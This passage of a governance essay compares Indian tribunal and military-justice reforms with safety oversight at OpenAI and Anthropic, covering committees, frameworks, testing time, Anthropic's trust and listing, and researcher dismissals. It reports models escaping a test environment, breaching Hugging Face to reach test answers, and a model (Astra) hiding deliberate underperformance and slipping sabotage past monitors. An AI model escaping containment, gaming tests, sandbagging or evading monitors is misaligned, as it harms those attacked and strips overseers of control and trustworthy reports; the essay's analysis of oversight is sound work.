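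Parliament then passed the bill in two days. The lower house approved it on 10 August amid opposition protests (Shrivastava, *Lok Sabha Passes Tribunals Reforms Bill 2026 Without Debate*), and the upper house did so the next day. Opposition members had walked out of the upper house because the chair would not let their leader speak, according to The Pioneer's *Parliament passes Tribunals Reforms Bill, 2026* (2026). The president signed the bill on 13 August (Chatterjee, *Tribunals Reforms Act, 2026 gets President's assent*). The Ministry of Law and Justice (2026) brought the whole Act into force on 25 August, exactly 44 years after the judgment in *Bedi*.

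The Act covers 16 tribunals, including the Armed Forces Tribunal, and provides for the commission at last. A former senior judge chairs it, with two other former judges and two technical members. The commission runs the selection of tribunal members through committees. In the text that the government introduced, the Lok Sabha's *The Tribunals Reforms Bill, 2026* (2026), each committee has four voting members:

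- a judge from the commission, who chairs the committee and has a casting vote
- a technical member of the commission
- a retired judge, whom the commission's chairperson nominates
- a senior civil servant, whom the government nominates

If the two judges agree, they can outvote the others. The committee recommends one person for each vacancy, with another on a waiting list, and the government must make the appointment within three months. This is an improvement on the old system, because a ministry could then choose from a panel of names and now mostly has to accept the committee's choice. However, the bill sets no penalty for missing the deadline, so the government can still leave a post vacant for as long as it is willing to put up with criticism.

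Members now serve five years instead of four, and there is no longer a minimum age. Arvind Datar, a senior lawyer, thinks a five-year term may still deter experienced lawyers (Datar, in *Legal Notes by Arvind Datar*). A more serious problem is that members can apply for reappointment. The committee considers applicants' past performance, so a member in the fourth year has a reason to worry about how the committee will see their record. Having judges lead the committee reduces this danger, but Canada removes it by giving judges tenure until retirement.

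Critics have mostly asked who controls the commission. The government appoints all five members. It must consult the Chief Justice of India about the three judges but not about the technical members, and the bill does not require it to follow the advice. Singh (2026) argues in *Who Appoints Appointers?* that the commission still has the old independence problem. The government also appoints the civil servant who runs the commission's secretariat. PRS Legislative Research notes in its summary, *The Tribunals Reforms Bill, 2026*, that the government still makes the rules on tribunal members' pay and other conditions.

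Funding will follow a similar pattern. Tribunals will state what they need, the commission will assess their requests, and the central government will decide the grants after Parliament has approved the spending, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Reforming India's Tribunal System* (2026). The Bureau, the government's publicity office, describes this as greater financial autonomy. The process will at least put an independent estimate on record. A minister can still fund only half of it, but will have to do so publicly.

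The bill's weakest rules for the Armed Forces Tribunal are those on discipline. The ministry that administers a tribunal conducts the preliminary inquiry into complaints against its members, including complaints that they abused their position or are "incompetent or inefficient". As long as the defence ministry administers the tribunal, it will be the first to judge complaints about the people who rule on its own cases. It could forward a weak complaint against a member who often rules against it, or drop a strong complaint against a member who favours it.

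The commission must hold a full inquiry before the government can remove anyone on those grounds. This is a substantial safeguard against outright dismissal, but it gives members little protection in the months before the inquiry ends. The bill also does not require the commission to examine a claim that a member is physically or mentally unfit to continue.

The bill did not move the tribunal to the law ministry or give it power over officials who ignore its orders. The law minister told the upper house that the bill made no change to tribunals' jurisdiction. The bill also allowed any selection committee formed under the 2021 Act before the new commission existed to complete its selections, despite any court judgment.

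Raina concludes that the Act fixes the particular defects the Court had identified but leaves the executive too much influence over appointments and discipline. That seems right, though perhaps a little harsh on the selection committees. For the next few years, the commission's practice will matter more than its design. Vacancies were also still a problem. On 15 September, three weeks after the Act took effect, the Supreme Court urged the government to consider temporarily extending sitting members' terms until it made new appointments (Jain (2026), in *Supreme Court Urges Centre To Extend Terms Of Present Tribunal Members*).

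### How outside review loses its force

India's defence ministry could weaken the tribunal without telling it how to decide a case. The tribunal could rule freely against the ministry and still achieve little if benches lacked members or officials took years to pay. An executive who never discusses findings with outside reviewers could similarly weaken them by leaving posts unfilled or delaying action on their findings, and might sincerely believe that he respects their independence.

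The comparison applies most directly to outside assessors whom an AI company pays or admits to its offices. A contract may give them complete freedom to criticise but still let the company decide how many people come, how long they stay and whether they return next year. Fixing their budget for several years, so that the company could not cut it after a bad report, would remove some of the pressure on them. The assessing organisation should also fill its own vacancies, because a company facing a launch date has little reason to approve a replacement quickly.

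Non-compliance is harder to fix, and an AI company's reviewers may be worse off than the Indian tribunal in this respect. A soldier who wins a pension knows whether the money has arrived and will usually complain if it hasn't. When a reviewer recommends a stronger safeguard, nobody is waiting for a payment, and the people it would protect may never hear of it. The company could at least be required to answer each recommendation in writing by a set date, with a copy to its board. The reviewers could also return to check the work, because otherwise the company could accept all their findings without acting on them.

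## OpenAI's safety committees: who appoints them and what they can stop

The Safety and Security Committee is the only OpenAI safety body that can stop a release the chief executive wants. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The staff who test models and the Safety Advisory Group that reads their results mostly give advice. The committee got its power after Microsoft had bypassed an earlier review board and after OpenAI's directors had dismissed the chief executive, who later returned. No public account shows the committee using that power.

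### The joint board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, at first had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to approve major new models before either company released them to users. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without that approval. Microsoft denied this to Kevin Roose of The New York Times in June 2024, then confirmed it after his article came out. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that an OpenAI director learned of the test from an employee, not from Sam Altman, the chief executive.

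The test was small, and there is no sign that it hurt anyone. But the joint board could only review what a product team brought to it, and the directors relied on executives to tell them when a team had skipped board review.

### The board that removed the chief executive

Caputo recounts that OpenAI's directors voted on 17 November 2023 to remove Altman as chief executive because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He was reinstated within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

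The directors had used their legal power to dismiss Altman, and no one had the authority to order them to reverse the decision. But more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of those employees also held shares that they expected to sell at a high price. The directors could have refused to back down and stayed on the board, but they risked losing most of the company's staff.

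Protecting OpenAI's directors from pressure by employees and investors is harder than the problem Congress faced with Article 37. A ban on coercion would not have helped the directors, because employees are free to resign and investors to take their money elsewhere. Caputo cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who doubted that unusual board structures could restrain the profit motive. Caputo himself concluded that a strong board is necessary but not sufficient, and that the safety staff below it also need protection. When he wrote in October 2024, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the change of board.

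On a less gloomy reading, employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they could not check, because the directors gave the public very little explanation. A board that had published a specific safety finding might have kept more of its staff.

### A committee without the chief executive

The first Safety and Security Committee, which Altman led, began with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices and could only make recommendations. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an "independent Board oversight committee" under Zico Kolter. Fortune (2024) reported that it would now supervise the safety evaluations of new models and could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

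Kolter's fellow members were retired general Paul Nakasone, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo. Of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing the plan, and OpenAI made formal commitments to both. The main one, according to Fortune (2025), is that decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the corporation's. He may attend all of the latter's meetings as an observer and has access to the information its directors receive about safety decisions.

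Under the memorandum with California, the committee can also require extra safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. That may be true, but before October 2025 OpenAI's board could have withdrawn those powers simply by voting to. Now the company would also have to explain that decision to two state attorneys general.

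Kolter's observer seat is also useful because, although he has no vote at the corporation, he can hear what its directors are told about a launch without waiting for Altman to pass it on. OpenAI's directors could not do this in the India case.

Keeping the chair off the corporation's board gives the committee some distance from the business. The other three original members had less distance because they also sat on OpenAI's board, Fortune reported. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, has since joined the committee and has only an observer's seat at the corporation. His appointment gives the committee a second member who can judge technical evidence for himself. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model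 evaluations, so the government loses his help with its own testing.

### The bodies in late 2026

The table applies the five questions from the first section to each body whose role OpenAI has published.

| Body | Who appoints it? | Who can remove its members? | Who decides what it examines? | Does its finding bind? | Who can correct interference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing teams | Company leadership | Company leadership | Written policy, within leadership's timetable | Only at some checkpoints inside the company | The board |
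| Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Company leadership | Written policy, and the group itself in doubtful cases | No | The board |
| Company leadership | The board | The board | Company leadership | Yes, unless the board reverses it | The board |
| Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | The committee | Yes, on releases | The two attorneys general |

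The role of a further body, the Mission Advisory Council, is much less clear. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote to the committee, the advisory group and the council, describing all three as bodies that "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI" (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Neither the *Preparedness Framework* nor the *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions the council, so neither gives it any power over a release.

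The testing teams have changed the most. According to TNW, the Preparedness team was the third safety team OpenAI had dismantled, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, although OpenAI denies disbanding it. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run the team. He held the role for about five months and now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. Five months gives a head of testing little time to build the standing needed to delay a launch.

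### What the advisory group can hold up

The first section described how the Safety Advisory Group works and how leadership can overrule it. Some less obvious rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also affect the group's independence.

The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and leadership expects to rotate the role. If members disagree about whether a model is dangerous, the chair, whom the chief executive chose, can settle the matter before it reaches the chief executive.

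Leadership also controls the rules. The group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, as it does on releases. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is a little stricter about changes to its own text. OpenAI must present material updates to the board's committee "for oversight" and publish its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need the committee's approval.

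One rule lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These are serious conditions, and the rule has some logic because holding back a model does less good when an equally dangerous one is already available. However, a reviewer who objects to a launch may have to argue about the whole market as well as the model.

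OpenAI also keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, so an executive who overrules the group has to expect that colleagues may find out. The public can't request this summary. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model, but not the group's recommendation.

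The framework's strongest protection applies no matter who sits on the group. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level if its abilities create a new kind of route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A reviewer who can cite this rule is in a stronger position than one who has only an opinion, but the rule helps only if someone decides that the model has reached the Critical level.

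### Less time to test

An early launch date limits what testers can find. Newspapers reported in 2024 and 2025 that some testers had little time.

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before its launch in March 2023. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the paper that invitations to a launch party had gone out before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

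OpenAI told the OECD that outside red teamers had several months with GPT-4o. This and the one-week figure can both be true, because the red teamers worked with earlier versions, while the one-week figure concerned the formal tests under the *Preparedness Framework*. Early access is valuable, but a later version may have abilities that the earlier one lacked.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, and that some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that testers found some of that model's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. If that is typical, a one-week review would miss problems that a careful team would find with more time.

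OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety official, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. Automation does make the number of days a poor measure of how much testing took place, since software can now run in an afternoon what once took people weeks. But automated tests mainly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and human testers took months to find the surprises in GPT-4. The newspaper accounts rely on anonymous sources who saw only part of the process.

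None of these reports describes an executive telling a tester to change a result. The testers knew the date and knew that a late objection would affect colleagues who had planned around that date. Caputo's idea of protecting them from removal would not have given them more time.

The commercial pressure has grown since then. TNW reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. He is not reported to have called safety testing a side quest, but a tester who wants another month to finish testing might reasonably wonder whether he would consider it one.

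### Astra: a delay without a named decision-maker

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, including the two-week training pause in August described in the first section, is the best evidence on whether OpenAI will now slow down for safety.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattack ability. In tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It had restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller ones. It released Astra on 3 September with tighter limits on the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

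The delay was real, but OpenAI announced at the same time that Astra had reached the level and that its safeguards were good enough. If OpenAI had confirmed the level in early August, it would have been much harder to continue training at a smaller scale, as it did, because the framework required a halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders could not tell whether a company followed this sequence because it was being cautious and needed time to gather evidence or because it wanted to avoid the halt.

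OpenAI said in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from December 2023. The two September announcements about Astra cite the framework's existing threshold and do not mention a new version.

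On 1 September, shortly before the launch, OpenAI was still carrying out a new round of red-teaming, although it had already concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. Testing up to the last day is hard to fault, but a serious finding on 2 September would have come after OpenAI had announced its decision.

OpenAI released Astra despite finding it harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) attributed this to Astra being better at controlling its visible reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

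OpenAI had reasons to release Astra, which was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. In one test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but good test results are harder to trust when a model is better at hiding its intentions. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding. Its two announcements do not explain who weighed it against the benefits of release, or whether anyone on the advisory group disagreed.

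### Automatic stops

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced controls that don't depend on a committee. If safety and research teams cannot show within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the company halts the process that triggered it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Astra and similar models must also pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, before staff can use them.

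Under these rules, people who want to continue something have to show that it is safe. Normally, a reviewer who wants to stop it would have to persuade an executive. The *Biagase* test is similar in that the government must disprove interference once the accused has some evidence of it. Such a default protects junior staff particularly well, since nobody has to take personal responsibility for the interruption.

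Someone still has to decide which models the rule covers. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reports that monitoring is now compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol. The research teams that help clear alerts may also be the teams whose work a halt would interrupt, which would give them a reason to dismiss an alert as a false alarm.

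### Whether the committee has ever stopped a model

On 9 September 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman about the agents that had broken into other companies' systems. The letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026) cites researchers who found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June. On 21 July the company first disclosed that its models were involved in the Hugging Face breach.

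Blumenthal asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in overseeing the investigation. He also asked whether OpenAI had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations, and requested a copy of each one. He wanted answers by 24 September. OpenAI's two announcements about Astra, published the week before his letter, do not mention the committee.

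The date matters because the committee can halt a release only if it knows there is a reason to. It can require reports from leadership, but directors will not ask for a report on an incident they have never heard of. The letter also quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. If the directors knew about those incidents, they could have acted before the breach became public; otherwise, the committee had much the same problem as the directors who missed the test in India.

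OpenAI has delayed models for safety reasons, but the known delays do not show whether the committee was involved. In July 2025 Altman announced that the company would postpone a model with freely downloadable weights to allow more safety tests. OpenAI released it in August. The company announced the 2026 training pause in its own name. In an interview with the Associated Press in late 2025, Kolter said the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until particular safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

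His silence is equally compatible with a strong committee and with one that approves whatever it receives. A strong committee might never need to use its power, because executives who expect an objection may fix the problem before the directors see it. There are good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous model confidential, but OpenAI could publish how many delays the committee has requested and how many it got without revealing anything about the models.

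## Anthropic's trust, safety policy and stock market listing

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. Anthropic's nearest equivalent, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has no published power to do so. The Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and since April 2026 it has had a say in who checks the company's risk assessments. It had no veto when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped a promise to pause unilaterally if its precautions fell behind its models.

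### The trustees

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial interest in the company's success. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number it elects rose in stages to a majority. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this arrangement as Anthropic's main addition to the public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public mission alongside profit.

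Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic had welcomed as a trustee in January, was no longer on the trust.

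In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic puts AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have, but none of the four trustees has made a career in it. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who is now on OpenAI's safety committee, left in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may be enough for choosing directors, but a trust that has to decide whether a risk assessment needs outside review should have at least one member who can find flaws in the assessment.

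Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when Fontaine joined. Trustees serve one-year terms, so they depend on their colleagues for renewal. This is much better than at OpenAI, where members of the advisory group depend on the chief executive. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

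The trustees' institutional independence is hard to judge because the main documents were still private in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in a particular way.

Accounts of the trust's other powers seem to conflict, but could both be right. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trust authority over daily management or strategy. According to loops, the company's charter requires Anthropic to notify the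 trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. So the trust can probably obstruct a sale of the company, but it has no obvious way to stop a launch except through the directors it elects.

### Four directors out of seven

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the trust chooses the directors for four of them. By October 2026 it had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; its president, his sister Daniela Amodei; and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

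That left three directors on each side. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. So for about five months, the trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one. Vacancies also weakened India's tribunals, but at Anthropic the trust was slow to fill its own seat, and nobody has shown that the company caused the delay.

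The trust also has only conditional control of one of its four seats, that of the "designated" director. If the trust picks a new director for this seat, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. If the staff side with the committee, the trust freely controls only three seats. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

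Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally requires an independent nominating committee but exempts a "controlled company". *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board. The trust's control of the board therefore allowed the company to put its president on the committee that can challenge the trust's choice.

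The staff vote is defensible because five trustees could make a bad decision, and employees know more about the company than almost anyone else. OpenAI's staff overturned their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote on a narrow question. But employees with shares may find it hard to support a trust that wants to slow the company down.

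### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. The trust kept its right to elect a majority of the board, and its share does not expire. The founders' power changed most.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, describes a single Class F share for a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the listing, holders of ordinary shares elected two of those directors and outside investors with preferred shares elected the third, but the founders now normally decide all three elections.

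Selling more shares cannot dilute the founders' vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, it is divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders' vote ends once their group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public shareholders hold the other 49.9 percent of the vote, while business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold shares that ordinarily carry no votes.

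Shareholders are therefore unlikely to be able to change the trust against the founders' wishes. Anthropic said in its 2023 description of the trust that very large majorities of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. loops found no such mechanism in the charter and concluded that it must be in the private trust agreement. The charter allows Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agree.

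Investors who dislike an expensive safety delay now have very few votes to use against it. This helps safety review by removing a source of pressure unrelated to whether a model is safe. But the chief executive and president are also founders, and their power over the company became more secure on the same day. In military terms, Anthropic limited interference from outside the chain of command while strengthening the commander.

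Financial pressure can also influence the company without a vote. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. That cash would let the company comfortably survive a pause of several weeks. A long pause would be much harder because the company would have to keep growing to pay for that much computing power.

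The listing did make one outside check easier to use. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit against the public mission only if they own at least 2 percent of the company. Once the company is listed, owning $2 million in shares is enough. Such a suit would still be hard to win because courts give directors considerable freedom. According to experts in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, Anthropic also has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

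### Who reviews a model

In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust chose both, and neither works for Anthropic. They have run or helped to run very large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they presumably depend on the company's staff to explain the technical evidence.

The board does not necessarily make the final decision on a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly required leaving such decisions to the directors. Before the 2026 rewrite, the safety policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversaw the policy. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the trust their decision, the supporting report and any feedback from staff or outsiders. Directors and trustees would therefore have seen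 any written objections, but the policy did not require them to approve the release.

When Anthropic adopted that procedure in October 2024, Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder. A co-founder is hard to intimidate, and Kaplan now helps decide how to vote the founders' share. But he also belongs to the leadership whose plans he was reviewing. By Lichtenberg's figures, each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, although each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that stake. Kaplan's review added a second executive's approval, which is useful but is not independent review.

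Before the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed staff to report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously to the same officer. Anthropic also promised a procedure that would protect those who reported from retaliation and send complaints about the officer to the board. That avoided the problem in Ranjit Thakur's case, since the officer would not handle complaints about himself. The procedure covered only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thought the policy itself was too weak could not use it to raise that concern.

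Anthropic's current safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and how it is handling them. Outsiders review some of these reports, and the policy covers how Anthropic selects the reviewers and what access they get.

On 29 April, Anthropic authorised the trust to request an outside review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the trust regularly. The approval power is valuable because the company can no longer choose a friendly reviewer on its own. However, Anthropic still proposes the candidates, and the trust relies on the company's briefings to know when to ask for a review. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will also accept embedded evaluators.

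The table answers the five questions for each body. The row for the Responsible Scaling Officer describes the policy before 2026.

| Body | Who appoints it? | Who can remove its members? | Who decides what it examines? | Does its finding bind? | Who can correct interference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Company leadership | Written policy | Yes, jointly with the chief executive | The board |
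| Outside reviewers of Risk Reports | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Anthropic, by not hiring them again | Written policy, with reviews at the trust's request | No | The trust |
| Board of directors | The trust (four seats) and normally the founders (three) | The trust for its own directors, with a possible staff vote on one | The board | Yes | Shareholders, through the courts |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Existing trustees, by not renewing a term | The trust, mostly from company briefings | Only on its choice of directors | Unclear without the trust agreement |

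### The promise to pause

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. The company promised to pause training if its models were about to reach a level whose safeguards it could not yet put in place. The promise applied whatever competitors did, which made it hard to keep and gave it much of its value.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unilateral commitment. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that Anthropic sets and updates itself. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors, which OpenAI's framework also addresses.

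Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer would let less careful ones set the pace. The prospectus seems to reflect the same view, since Mowshowitz reads it as ruling out any slowdown that the rest of the industry does not join. This is a serious argument, because if three companies are about to build the same dangerous system, little is gained when only the most cautious one stops. But the argument applies equally to every competitor, so if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

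The research organisation GovAI cautiously welcomed the change. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company would not follow. GovAI values the Risk Reports for their transparency, although they still rely largely on the company's own account of itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

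Other critics were much harsher. On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to TNW's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February change. The prospectus gives the accusation some support. In Mowshowitz's reading, it presents self-improving AI as the core business plan and warns that the business will lose to rivals if Anthropic fails to achieve it.

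The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should have done instead. The statement is good evidence that the company's reputation for caution is disputed, but it reveals little about how the company reviews its models.

No independent body had to consent to the February change. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The trustees could object but could not directly stop an amendment.

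They could not have relied on a majority of the board either. Narasimhan joined on 14 April, seven weeks after the new policy took effect, so the trust had chosen at most three of the directors serving in February. Even if all three had voted against the change, they would only have tied with the Amodeis and Razavi, and there is no public sign that any of the three wanted to block it. The trust could later have replaced its directors with people who would restore the promise, but that would have been a drastic response to a policy dispute.

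### Protecting the reviewer and protecting the rule

Anthropic weakened the rule in February and strengthened outside review nine weeks later. A reviewer approved by the trust may now feel freer to write that a model is dangerous. Under the old policy, such a finding could have obliged the company to stop, but now the company has more room to accept the finding, publish it and continue.

The military reforms mostly protected the people who decide cases. A commander who wanted a conviction might stack the panel, as in *Riesbeck*, but only the legislature could change the definition of the offence. At an AI company, the executives who want a launch can also propose changes to the standard that the model has to meet. If that standard were weakened, guaranteed tenure would not help a reviewer much, because he could apply the new standard honestly and still have to clear the model.

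Even a protected rule can fail if the reviewer is weak. A company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to find that the model has not crossed it, and a stricter rule puts more pressure on the reviewer. That pressure is the best argument for the February change from the reviewer's point of view, since a reviewer may speak more frankly when a finding cannot by itself stop the company's main project. The argument would be more convincing if someone outside the leadership could still order a pause after reading the report.

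Companies also need to be able to correct their rules. The 2023 policy covered models that did not yet exist, so some of its requirements were bound to look wrong later. If nobody could amend a rule, people would probably ignore it or quietly reinterpret it, which is worse than changing it in public.

Anthropic could make its safety policy harder to weaken by requiring the trust's consent to any change that loosens a safeguard. The trust already approves outside reviewers, so this would expand its role only modestly. The requirement would have to be in the charter, because the company could remove it from the policy in the next version. The policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months.

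When Congress narrowed Article 37 in 2019, it applied the new text only to violations committed after a set date, so nobody could use it to rescue a case already under way. A company could similarly apply a looser rule only to models whose training begins after the change. Executives could then relax the policy for future models, but not to release one that had just failed its review.

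## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, which they deny. A week later, the three wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI to warn that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them, but whatever the reason, the dismissals could make the company's remaining safety reviewers less independent of its leadership.

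### From the Hugging Face breach to the dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Instead of solving it, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which might have held the test answers. They remained uncontained for more than four days, according to an August letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

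OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and had studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, also worked on the breach investigation and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring.

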